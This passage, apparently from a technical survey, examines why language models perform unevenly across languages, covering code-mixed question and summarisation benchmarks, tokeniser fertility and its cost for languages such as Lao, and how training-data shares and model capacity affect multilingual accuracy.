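Every model did worse on English text when it contained Arabic nouns, but English nouns improved results on Arabic text. This is probably because nouns carry much of a question's content, and a model that is weak in Arabic may handle the English noun better than the Arabic one. The size of the gains fits this explanation, since Mistral gained 13 points and ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, gained one. The large models gained nothing from English nouns in German and French, where they were already nearly as good as in English.

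Mohamed and colleagues also replaced about 20% of the words in English text at random, ignoring grammar. They expected this to hurt performance more than replacement that followed grammar, but for most models the effect was about the same or slightly smaller. Broken grammar is therefore probably not the main problem. Both versions remove English words that the model understood.

The models in that study date from 2024, and none of the languages is Indic or Southeast Asian, but there is similar evidence from India. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of 1,451 papers, describes an experiment on knowledge questions in which accuracy in Indian languages was up to about 50 points below English, while accuracy on mixed-language versions was within about 5 points of English. Someone deciding whether to type in pure Hindi or in a mixture needs a comparison with pure Hindi, which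 *Indi-RomCoM* doesn't provide.

Telling a model that the input mixes languages does not reliably improve its accuracy. When Mohamed and colleagues added such a line to the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy on English with Chinese nouns rose from 65% to 72%, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 67% to 50%.

### Separating script from mixing

CodeMixQA contains 1,000 difficult factual questions that GPT-5.2 rewrote as mixtures of English and another language, including Indonesian and Toba Batak, a language of northern Sumatra. The Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu mixtures each have one version in the native script and one in Latin letters. Across 11 models, scores fell by an average of about 11% relative to English. GPT-4.1's score fell from 40.1 to 36.8 out of 100.

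The paper reports no clear pattern between the scripts. That is true of the average, but individual models differ a lot:

| Model | English | Bengali (native / Latin) | Hindi (native / Latin) | Marathi (native / Latin) | Urdu (native / Latin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 35.3 / 35.7 | 37.4 / 37.4 | 35.7 / 35.1 | 36.0 / 36.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.3 | 23.6 / 19.3 | 23.4 / 21.6 | 23.1 / 18.4 | 21.1 / 21.2 |
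| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.3 | 17.7 / 11.8 | 17.8 / 14.6 | 19.2 / 11.7 | 13.9 / 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.0 | 10.8 / 11.5 | 11.4 / 11.4 | 10.2 / 11.9 | 11.1 / 11.2 |

GPT-4.1 handles mixed Marathi about equally well in Devanagari and Latin letters. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from the same company, loses more than a third of its score when the text is in Latin letters. Developers can't assume that one model's result will hold for another, even from the same company. All the scores are low because the source questions are hard, so a difference of a few points can be a large share of what a model gets right.

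CodeMixQA has no unmixed Hindi or Bengali version, so it can't show whether the English words helped.

Native speakers in the study also rated the naturalness of GPT-5.2's mixed sentences from 1 to 5. The average was 3.88 when the prompt required the grammar of the local language and 2.99 when it required English grammar with local words inserted. With English grammar, the average for French was 1.09. This fits the idea of a matrix language, since French speakers who mix in English usually keep French grammar.

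Models scored slightly better on the less natural version, averaging 14.9 rather than 14.4. That difference is too small to prove that models handle English grammar better, but it suggests that a mixed-language test can be unnatural without being harder. A good score therefore doesn't show that the test resembles real messages.

Generated test questions can also lose their original meaning. Toba Batak speakers rated GPT-5.2's sentences below 3 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, whichever method it used. GPT-4.1 had its lowest score, 33.6, in Toba Batak, but some of those errors must come from questions whose meaning had changed.

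### Mandarin, Tamil and Malay mixed with English

For Southeast Asia, *CS-Sum* (Suresh, Surana and colleagues, 2025) used test dialogues written by people rather than machines. Seven native speakers of each language, all university students, rewrote English dialogues in the mixed language they use themselves. This produced 1,320 dialogues in Mandarin and English, 1,000 in Tamil and English, and 918 in Malay and English. Tamil is usually the matrix language in the Tamil dialogues, while the Malay and Mandarin ones alternate more evenly between the two languages. Ten models then summarised each dialogue in English.

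Summarising is a harder test than labelling a post as positive or negative, because the model has to keep track of who said what, but it is also harder to score. In one summary, Gemma 2 9B confused who had confirmed a conference's location and invented opinions for the speakers. The summary still scored 0.903 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.91 on all three language pairs, so BERTScore hardly separates a good summary from a false one.

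Automatic scores can also make a model look worse than it is. Several models scored poorly on the Mandarin dialogues although they had plenty of Mandarin in their training data. Suresh and colleagues read the output and found that some summaries were partly or entirely in Chinese. These summaries often had fewer errors of meaning than the English summaries of the Tamil and Malay dialogues.

Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case. It scored 0.11 for Mandarin and 0.27 for Tamil on METEOR, a metric based on matching words. When it first translated the dialogue into English, the Mandarin score nearly tripled, while the Tamil and Malay scores fell by about a tenth. This suggests that the problem was the language of the reply, not the model's understanding of Mandarin. A developer could probably correct the reply language far more easily than a failure to understand.

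GPT-4o was the best model overall, and the others had at most 9 billion parameters, so the scores are out of date. The problems with measuring them still apply.

### Machine-made mixing and real messages

A language model can imitate the mixing of English with some languages better than with others. Suresh and colleagues had Gemini 2 Flash convert 19,014 English dialogues into mixed ones and compared its switching patterns with those of their human writers. The distance between the two, where 0 means identical patterns, was 0.10 for Tamil, 0.15 for Malay and 0.49 for Mandarin. A close match in switching patterns doesn't guarantee natural sentences, though. Sheth and colleagues report that people find only 60–65% of machine-made mixed text acceptable, and Mazumder and Anil warn that popular mixing metrics correlate poorly with such judgements.

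Generated test messages could be harder than real ones because unnatural switches may confuse a model. Mazumder and Anil cite evidence that larger LLMs assign higher probability to natural switches than to artificial ones. But generated text also tends to be tidy, which could make the test easier. It is unlikely to contain *ni* for *nahi*, a half-finished sentence or a Tamil ending attached to an English verb. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for a typical chatbot.

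People may also mix languages differently with a chatbot than with friends. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba chat with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. Most people there use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. The students switched languages between messages but rarely within one. English dominated, but the share of messages in the Creole or Spanish rose from 15% in a conversation about university to 24% in one about food and culture.

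The chatbot opened every conversation in English and had instructions to reply in a single language, which may have discouraged users from mixing languages. The study also provides little evidence about India, where people often mix languages within a sentence on social media. It does show that some users ask one question in English and the next in another language, which a test made only of single mixed sentences can miss.

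### A test in four forms

The following procedure works for any language that people write in both its own script and Latin letters. Malay, Indonesian and Filipino are normally written in Latin letters, so tests in these languages omit the native-script form and use the other three.

A good test starts with real mixed messages from the people who will use the service, collected with their consent and without personal details. The spelling mistakes and abbreviations should stay in. Bilingual speakers then write the same request in English and in the unmixed language, once in its own script and once in Latin letters. The fever question at the beginning shows the four forms. Starting from a real message keeps the mixed version natural, whereas starting from English tends to produce English sentences with foreign words in them.

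**Compare neighbouring forms.** Let $a_E$, $a_N$, $a_L$ and $a_M$ be a model's accuracy in English, native script, Latin letters and mixed text. The total gap then splits into three parts:

$$a_E - a_M = \underbrace{(a_E - a_N)}_{\text{language}} + \underbrace{(a_N - a_L)}_{\text{script}} + \underbrace{(a_L - a_M)}_{\text{mixing}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 90% in English, 84% in Hindi written in Devanagari, 76% in Romanised Hindi and 81% in mixed text. The model loses 6 points from the change of language and 8 from the change of script, then regains 5 from mixing, which leaves mixed text 9 points below English. A developer who tested only the English and mixed forms would blame mixing for the gap, even though mixing raised the score. The change of script causes the largest loss, so the developer should work on Romanised spelling first. Each request appears in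 all four forms, so the paired standard error calculation given earlier applies to each of these differences.

**Score meaning, language and script separately.** Decide in advance which reply languages are acceptable. A reasonable rule for many services is that the reply should match the user's latest message, and that either plain or mixed Hindi is acceptable after a mixed one. Replies to the parent's mixed message might then score as follows:

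| Reply | Meaning | Language | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice in mixed Hindi, Latin letters | pass | pass | pass |
| Correct advice in Hindi, Devanagari | pass | pass | fail |
| Correct advice in English | pass | fail | pass |
| Advice about a cough, in mixed Hindi, Latin letters | fail | pass | pass |

A program can reliably check the script, since Devanagari and Latin letters have different character codes. The language is harder to check, because Romanised Hindi and English share an alphabet. Bush and colleagues had an LLM label the languages in each message and then corrected the labels by hand, which is a sensible compromise for a small test. Bilingual speakers should judge a reply's meaning without marking it down for its language.

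Tests should include some conversations in which the user asks in English and follows up in Hindi, or the reverse. Bush and colleagues told their chatbot to answer in the language of the latest message, but it sometimes used another one, and some students then switched languages to match it.

**Tests should use the same instructions as the service.** If the prompt doesn't mention the reply language, many models will answer in English. Adding a line about it may fix that, but the Llama and Qwen results above show that a line about language can also raise or lower accuracy by several points. After any such change, testers should score both the language and the meaning of the replies again.

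## How tokenisation makes some languages cost more

A model can cost several times as much to use in Lao as in English, even if it answers equally well in both, because many tokenisers split Lao text into far more tokens. This splitting may also lower accuracy, although researchers disagree about how much.

### How a tokeniser gets its vocabulary

Many tokenisers use *byte-pair encoding* (BPE). In its simplest form, BPE starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a training text, and joins that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size that the developer has chosen. Suppose the training text contains "salt" five times, "sand" three times, "melt" twice, and the Hindi word नमक ("salt") twice:

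| Merge | Most frequent pair | salt | sand | melt | नमक |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | s·a·l·t | s·a·n·d | m·e·l·t | न·म·क |
| 1 | s + a (8 times) | sa·l·t | sa·n·d | m·e·l·t | न·म·क |
| 2 | l + t (7 times) | sa·lt | sa·n·d | m·e·lt | न·म·क |
| 3 | sa + lt (5 times) | salt | sa·n·d | m·e·lt | न·म·क |

After three merges, "salt" is one token and नमक is still three. The difference comes from how often each word appears, not from Hindi itself. If नमक had appeared ten times, the first two merges would have made it a single token, and "salt" would have ended up as three.

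Most current tokenisers start from bytes instead of characters, so that they can represent any text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, but a character in Devanagari, Thai, Lao, Khmer or Burmese script takes three. "Salt" therefore starts as four pieces and नमक as nine, written here in the usual hexadecimal notation:

E0 A4 A8 · E0 A4 AE · E0 A4 95

All three letters in नमक begin with the same two bytes. That pair occurs six times in the toy text, so BPE joins it in the third merge. The fourth merge completes "salt", but नमक still takes six tokens, two for each letter.

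Before any merging, the tokeniser splits the text into chunks, usually at spaces and punctuation, and BPE can't join pieces across a split. This step, called *pre-tokenisation*, can go wrong in Indic scripts. A rule that defines a word as an unbroken run of letters will cut पानी ("water") at its vowel signs, the same mistake that broke the instruction checkers described earlier. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) investigates why Nepali has high *fertility*, the number of tokens per word. The researchers first collected more Nepali text, which didn't help. They then varied Nepali's share of the tokeniser's training text, but fertility still didn't change because the splitting rule was keeping it high.

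Some languages need many more tokens than others for the same content, even when their tokenisers have the same vocabulary size and are trained on the same amount of data. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from about 7,000 tokenisers, each trained on one of 97 languages. Vocabulary size and pre-tokenisation both affected the differences.

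### Token counts in current models

Petrov et al. (2023) and Ahia et al. (2023) were among the first to describe the problem. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) cites Petrov et al. for the concern that tokenisers systematically disadvantage some languages, and Ahia et al. for large differences in what users pay.

The differences remain large in Southeast Asia. Han and colleagues found that Lao has a relative fertility of nearly 7.0 with GPT-5's tokeniser and 2.3 with Gemini 3 Pro's. Burmese and Khmer also need more tokens than English, while Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, which use Latin letters, need about as many as English. Lao characters take three bytes in UTF-8 with either tokeniser, so most of the difference between the two Lao figures must come from the developers' choices.

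A tokeniser can also split words into far more tokens in one language than in a related one. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) measured the older multilingual model mGPT at 16.39 tokens per word in Kannada, compared with 6.19 in Telugu. A tokeniser built for Kannada alone used 1.59.

OpenAI probably still uses the same tokeniser. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about LLMs, reports a test in which seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 gave identical token counts on each of 31 texts. Willison treats the whole family as sharing one tokeniser, although OpenAI had not confirmed this and the test didn't include GPT-5 itself.

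Anthropic changed its tokeniser with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The company said that the same input could now take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, at an unchanged price per token. Willison measured 1.46 times as many on one long English prompt. Such a change can make relative fertility misleading. If English takes 1.35 times as many tokens and Lao takes the same number as before, Lao's relative fertility falls by about a quarter, but Lao speakers still pay the same amount. A comparison of models should therefore include the number of tokens for a typical message as well as the ratio to English.

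### What the extra tokens cost

The price on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose a user sends a text that would take 1,000 tokens in English and gets a reply of the same length:

| Language | Tokens each way | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | $0.010 | $0.050 | $0.060 |
| Lao, relative fertility 2.3 | 2,300 | $0.023 | $0.115 | $0.138 |
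| Lao, relative fertility 7.0 | 7,000 | $0.070 | $0.350 | $0.420 |

The middle row shows what Lao would cost at OpenAI's prices with a tokeniser as efficient as Gemini 3 Pro's. Over 100,000 exchanges, the totals would be $6,000, $13,800 and $42,000. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is a fifth cheaper, according to Willison, but an equal price cut for all languages doesn't change the ratio between them.

Choosing a cheaper model doesn't fully make up for the difference. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 per million tokens for GPT-6 Sol, a fifth of Astra's price. At a relative fertility of 7.0, the same exchange in Lao costs $0.084 with Sol, more than it costs in English with Astra.

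Actual bills will often differ by less than a factor of seven. When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning tokens also count as output. If the model used 2,000 tokens of English reasoning in both cases, the exchange would cost $0.16 in English and $0.52 in Lao, a ratio of about 3.3. A service's fixed English instructions also cost the same whatever language the user writes in.

Token counts also determine how much text fits into the *context window*, the maximum that a model can process at once. At a relative fertility of 7.0, a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much Lao text as would take about 18,000 tokens in English, or about 56,000 at 2.3. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens but can write at most 128,000 in one reply. Replies in Lao also take longer to generate because they use more tokens.

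Long documents can cost even more in Lao because Astra's input price doubles for the whole request once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A report that takes 40,000 tokens in English costs $0.40 to process. The same report takes 280,000 tokens in Lao, which is over the threshold, so it costs $5.60, or 14 times as much. Splitting the report into two requests would halve the Lao cost, if the task allows it.

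### Fairer tokenisers

One way to narrow these differences is to change how BPE chooses its merges. Ordinary BPE picks the most frequent pair in the whole training text, which favours the languages with the most text. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) proposes finding the language with the worst compression at each step and merging the most frequent pair within that language. If compression in the toy text were measured by comparing "salt" with नमक, the first three merges would all come from the Hindi text and would reduce नमक from nine pieces to four, the same as "salt". The method makes token counts more equal but slightly worsens overall compression.

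*Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) presents a different tokeniser design for low-resource languages. The design needed almost as few tokens as separate tokenisers built for each language, and its token counts for the same content varied less across languages than those of an ordinary shared tokeniser. The performance tests covered classification tasks, such as sentiment and hate speech, and how similarly models represented sentences. None required a model to write, so they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would write better.

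A simpler remedy is to give small languages a larger share of the tokeniser's training text, but this can make models worse at predicting text in those languages. Meister and colleagues trained 123 models with 54 tokenisers and measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. In five comparisons, they gave the languages other than English equal shares of the tokeniser's training text instead of shares based on how much text existed. In all five, prediction got worse on average for the 15 languages with the least text.

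Meister and colleagues then gave the largest shares to the languages with the least text. Tamil received the most, and the model's predictions for it got worse than those for any other language. They suspect that the model didn't have enough Tamil text to learn what all the new tokens meant. When they trained on a larger collection without repeating any of it, the harm to Tamil was about half as large.

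Excluding a language from the tokeniser's training text also made predictions worse in all 31 languages. Extending coverage from the six languages with the most text to all 31 improved predictions in 30 of them, with almost no effect on English. Meister and colleagues therefore recommend starting with language shares that match the amount of available text and testing any departure from them. Their models had only 1.27 billion parameters, so a much larger model might make better use of the extra tokens.

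Adding tokens for a small language, such as Tamil, can therefore lower the price of processing its text but make the model worse at the language.

### Does high fertility lower accuracy?

Models usually do worse in languages with high fertility, meaning more tokens per word. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects, mainly in African languages. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but the trend was statistically significant in only 24, and in 12 after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with accuracy 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower.

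The paper acknowledges that this can't isolate the tokeniser's effect, because languages with little training text also tend to have high fertility. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate the two, although it measured models' internal activity instead of their accuracy. A language's share of web text still predicted differences from English after the researchers accounted for fertility. Fertility was still linked, more weakly, to one of their two measures, but not to the other.

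In research on Latin, lower fertility (fewer tokens per word) went with much better scores on several language tasks across 12 tokenisers. *LAMB* (2026) describes a counterexample, a model with the highest fertility of any built specifically for Latin and also the best scores. Its developers suspect that low fertility is partly a sign that the tokeniser and the model learned from similar text.

Experiments that change only the tokeniser give stronger evidence, and they find a limited effect. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) trained Spanish models with a tokeniser made for Spanish. On one test, the gap with English was then only 1.1 points. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the gap shrank from 14.3 points to 11.8, so the tokeniser explained about a sixth of it.

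Part of the benefit of a more efficient tokeniser comes from training on more text, because the same number of tokens covers more words. When Meister and colleagues accounted for this, the links between tokeniser properties and prediction weakened, but about three-fifths of the significant correlations within single languages remained significant.

A better tokeniser might also help a model apply what it learned in English to other languages. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) tests this with 39 models of 1 billion parameters each, trained on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese alone, or on English and one of the others. The least efficient tokeniser divided 64,000 tokens among 419 languages, while the most efficient ones divided the same number between two.

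The more efficient tokenisers improved prediction in every language pair. They also made these models' internal representations of a sentence and its translation more similar, and facts in Arabic and English shared more parameters. But the benefit of adding English text when training on another language (cross-lingual transfer) stayed almost the same. With every tokeniser, French gained from English, German neither gained nor lost, and Arabic and Chinese got slightly worse.

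All five of these languages have plenty of text from which a model can learn new tokens, which may explain why this result differs from the Tamil one. Von Rad and colleagues tested no low-resource languages, so their results can't show whether Lao would benefit in the same way.

The strongest models can get good results despite high fertility. GPT-5.6 Luna tied with Gemini 3.7 Flash on translation into Han and colleagues' low-resource languages, although it probably uses the tokeniser that needs seven times as many tokens for Lao. However, five of those eight languages use Latin letters, so the average could hide a weakness in Lao. Fertility also can't explain why models sometimes do worse in English than in other languages. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o answered 94%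 of short comprehension questions correctly in Spanish and 82% in English, even though English usually takes fewer tokens.

### Replacing a tokeniser

A developer who gives an existing model a better tokeniser must also change the model. For every token in its vocabulary, the model has learned an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the token in its calculations. If token number 5,000 stood for a Lao syllable in the new vocabulary instead of an English word, the model would still process it as the English word. The new tokens need their own embeddings, and the model needs further training to use them.

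Developers therefore often keep the old tokens and add new ones, but the new tokens' embeddings take up memory. In the models that von Rad and colleagues trained, each embedding has 2,048 numbers, so 64,000 tokens require about 131 million numbers. That is roughly an eighth of a model with 1 billion parameters, and many models store a second set of the same size for choosing the next token. Embeddings make up a much smaller share of a large model.

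*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a new vocabulary reduced the average for eight Indic languages from 3.55 tokens per word to 2.18, or by 38.6%. The reduction was 19% for Hindi, which was already the most efficient, and 47% for Gujarati. At the same price per token, a Gujarati text would cost a little over half as much as before. The developers also tried adding 64,000 tokens, which lowered the average further, but they rejected that version because it needed a second embedding matrix and made one language worse.

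Customers can't change a closed model's tokeniser, but they can compare the costs of the models they are considering by counting the tokens each one uses for a few hundred real messages and multiplying by current prices. This takes far less work than testing accuracy.

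## How training data and model capacity shape the gap

Changing only the tokeniser closed a small part of the gap in the experiments described above. Two other causes are the amount of training text in each language and the number of parameters that all the languages have to share.

### Grammar in 101 languages

In a simple grammar test, accuracy closely follows the amount of text available in each language. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, gave models pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". A model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The 121,305 pairs cover 101 languages, sorted into four tiers by the number of tokens in Common Crawl. The table gives accuracy in percent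 before and after post-training.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Gemma 4 31B (before / after) | Average of six models (before / after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 98.9 / 91.8 | 97.9 / 94.5 |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 97.8 / 87.0 | 93.9 / 89.9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 88.2 / 77.0 | 83.2 / 79.0 |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 68.6 / 61.1 | 65.3 / 62.5 |

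Accuracy rises with every tier, but by less each time. Gemma's base model gains almost 20 points between the bottom tier and the next, but only one point between the second-highest tier and the top. If the training text itself causes the improvement, adding more should raise accuracy in Gujarati, which is in the second-lowest tier, far more than in Portuguese, which is in the second-highest.

In the bottom tier of 36 languages, all the models averaged between 61% and 69%, but few of the languages had scores close to those averages. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 22 points, so it did well in some of these languages and no better than guessing in others. The tier also includes Gothic and Hittite, which nobody speaks today.

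The tiers are approximate because they rely on Common Crawl as a stand-in for the models' training data, which none of the developers has released. The test also covers only subject-verb agreement. Thai, Vietnamese and Khmer verbs don't change to match the subject, so the test can't include those languages.

### Why post-training lowered the scores

The post-trained versions did worse than the base models in every tier. Post-training uses mostly high-resource languages, and it adjusts parameters that the other languages also depend on. With each sentence pair counted once, Gemma 4 31B went from right to wrong on 14.5% of the pairs after post-training and from wrong to right on 2.9%.

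Most of the sentence pairs that Gemma later got wrong were ones where the base model had only weakly preferred the correct sentence. Chen and Jumelet measured this preference as a margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences. The median margin was 5.0 for the pairs that Gemma later got wrong and 8.0 for those it still got right. A disturbance of the same size would therefore flip more answers in a language that the model had learned less firmly. Margins aren't the whole explanation, because even at equal margins, the odds of a correct answer becoming wrong were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the bottom tier than in the top one, depending on the model family.

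Some of the loss may come from how the researchers measured it. They scored base models on plain sentences and post-trained models on the same sentences inside a chat format. When they instead asked Gemma 4 31B which of two sentences was correct, the base model scored 84.4% and the post-trained version 82.3%, a drop of about 2 points, compared with 9.5 in the probability test. The post-trained version thus seems to retain much of the grammatical knowledge, even though its probabilities reflect it less well.

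The loss in above-chance accuracy also varied widely between model families, from 1.4% for the small multilingual model TinyAya to 30.9% for Gemma 4 31B. Developers have published too little about their post-training to show which step is responsible.

### Knowledge tests, then and now

Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-ProX*, tested knowledge and reasoning with 11,829 difficult questions, each with up to ten options, in 29 languages. These are the accuracies of three models from the first half of 2025:

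| Model | English | Chinese | Indonesian | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 53.4 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.5 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 52.8 | 32.4 | 8.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored within about 2 points of its English result in Chinese, Indonesian and Hindi, but more than 20 points below it in Yoruba and Wolof. An LLM translated the questions, and professional translators rated samples in 15 of the languages. They rated the accuracy of the Yoruba and Wolof translations just over 4 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for Chinese, so translation errors may account for a little of the gap.

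Newer models have closed much of the gap. Anthropic reports that on a translated version of MMLU, its four current Claude models reach 94.0–99.2% of their English score in Swahili and 87.0–98.5% in Yoruba. An earlier version of the page with these results listed a range of 52.7–80.3% for Yoruba. MMLU is easier than MMLU-ProX, so the gap in Yoruba might still be larger on a harder test.

Models still answer questions about local facts more accurately in languages with more text on the web. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested six leading commercial and open models on 100 questions about Nigerian statistics in each of five languages. Accuracy was highest in English, followed by Nigerian Pidgin, then Hausa and Igbo, then Yoruba. The languages rank in the same order by their presence on the web.

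Deliberate training can make a model's performance in a language depend less on how much web data that language has, at least for some skills. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) measured how often models reason in the user's language. Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, did so 72% of the time in the languages with the most web pages but only 5% of the time in those with the fewest. For a version of Tiny Aya trained specifically to reason in many languages, the rate fell only from 99% to about 94%. The measure covers the language of the reasoning and not its correctness, so Tiny Aya's answers may not have been equally good across languages.

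### When Spanish beats English

If data volume decided everything, English would always come first. In the February 2026 study that found GPT-4o more accurate in Spanish than in English, Moskvina and colleagues tested three models in 12 languages with 40 short items like this one: John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary; did Mary deceive Lucy? These are the estimated accuracies, in percent, for some of the languages:

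| | Spanish | Italian | Catalan | English | Greek | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 89 | 92 | 82 | 72 | 59 |
| Grok-3 | 92 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 66 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91 | 93 | 77 | 75 | 63 | 51 |
| Native speakers | 95 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 98 |

English ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has a small fraction of the text that English has.

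Relatedness could explain the Catalan result, because a model can reuse what it learned from Spanish, French and Italian. Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy was higher in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish. That finding is weaker than its statistics suggest, because they chose Spanish as the reference after seeing that it did best, and Spanish is one of the 12 languages. The analysis also includes thousands of responses per language but only 12 languages, three of them Romance, which is too few to separate relatedness from anything else those three share.

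Relatedness doesn't explain why English itself did badly. Spanish might have benefited from cleaner training text, but the study didn't measure text quality. The amount of scripture in FineWeb2 showed that counts of web text don't reflect its quality.

The design of the test more likely caused at least some of these results. Japanese has far more web text than Catalan, but all three models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing yes or no in Japanese. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the script and limited data caused this. However, DeepSeek-V3 scored 72.9% in Japanese and 79.6% in English on the much harder questions in MMLU-ProX, so it can plainly read Japanese. Its low score here more likely comes from this particular sentence pattern, its Japanese translation, or the instruction to answer in one word, which kept the model from working out who deceived whom before answering.

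GPT-4o shows a similar oddity in MMLU-ProX, where it scored 59.9% in English, 68.6% in Spanish and 70.4% in Vietnamese. Its successor, GPT-4.1, did better in English than in any other language. GPT-4o's low English score is therefore probably due to a quirk of that model or to how its answers were extracted for scoring, and it is weak evidence about the value of English data.

### How developers set each language's share

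A common rule sets the share $p_i$ of language $i$ in the training text from its number of available tokens $n_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, each language's share of the training data matches its share of the available text, while $\alpha = 0$ gives every language the same share. Values in between increase the shares of small languages. Some papers call $1/\alpha$ the *sampling temperature*, so a higher temperature means more equal shares.

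Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Khmer, and trains a model on 1,000 billion tokens in total:

| $\alpha$ | Khmer share | Passes through the Khmer text | English tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 999 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 | 969 billion |
| 0.3 | 11% | about 110 | 888 billion |
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 500 billion |

Setting $\alpha = 0.3$ cuts the number of English tokens by only about a ninth and multiplies the number of Khmer tokens by more than a hundred. But the model sees the same billion Khmer tokens about 110 times, and it learns less from each repetition.

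Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a set of 774 training experiments, give a formula for this loss of value. If a language has $U$ unique tokens and the model trains on $D$ tokens of it, with $D > U$, the repeated text is worth

$$S(D; U) = U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda (D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

unique tokens, where $\lambda$ measures how fast repetition loses its value. However long training continues, the result can't exceed $U(1 + 1/\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, 110 passes through the Khmer text would be worth about 11 billion fresh tokens, and so would 500 passes. Beyond a certain point, a higher share for Khmer takes text away from English and gives Khmer almost nothing in return. In the ATLAS experiments, even Hindi reached the stage where repetition brought diminishing returns.

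One alternative, called UniMax, aims to give languages equal shares of the training data but limits how many times any language's text can be repeated. However, Bush and colleagues cite research in which an unequal mixture did better than a balanced one.

The effect of $\alpha$ also depends strongly on the number of languages. If the developer adds 99 more languages with 1 billion tokens each and keeps $\alpha = 0.3$, English's share falls from 89% to about 7%, and Khmer's falls from 11% to just under 1%.

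### The curse of multilinguality

Each language a developer adds takes up part of the training run and the model's capacity. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the *curse of multilinguality*. Early work on it includes Conneau et al. (2019) and Chang et al. (2024), the second of which trained models on 250 languages. According to Bush and colleagues' summary of that study, adding text in other languages helped a low-resource language about as much as enlarging its own text by up to a third, and helped more if the added languages had similar grammar. The added text made the models worse in high-resource languages. The same mixture can therefore improve a model's Khmer but harm its English, which already has enough text and gains little from other languages.

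Longpre and colleagues tried to put numbers on the trade-off. They trained models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters on different numbers of languages, and modelled the prediction error (loss) in each language as

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{a}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{b}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters, and $D$ the number of training tokens in the given language. $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

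The first fraction is the part of the error that depends on model capacity. The fitted value of $\phi$ is 0.11, so this part is $50^{0.11} \approx 1.54$ times as large with 50 languages as with one. The second fraction is the part that depends on data. Here $\psi$ is −0.04, so this part is only $50^{-0.04} \approx 0.86$ times as large with 50 languages as with one, if the number of tokens per language stays the same. The languages compete for parameters, but the model also learns things from each that help it with the others.

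A developer can use the formula to work out how much larger a model must be to serve more languages without getting worse at the old ones. Multiplying the number of languages by $r$ leaves both fractions unchanged if

$$N' = N\,r^{\phi/a}, \qquad D' = D\,r^{\psi/b}$$

Longpre and colleagues calculate that a model covering four times as many languages needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many training tokens in total, which is about 32% less text per language. For example, if a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 10 languages with 100 billion tokens each, a version for 40 languages would need about 11 billion parameters and 2,740 billion tokens, or 68.5 billion per language.

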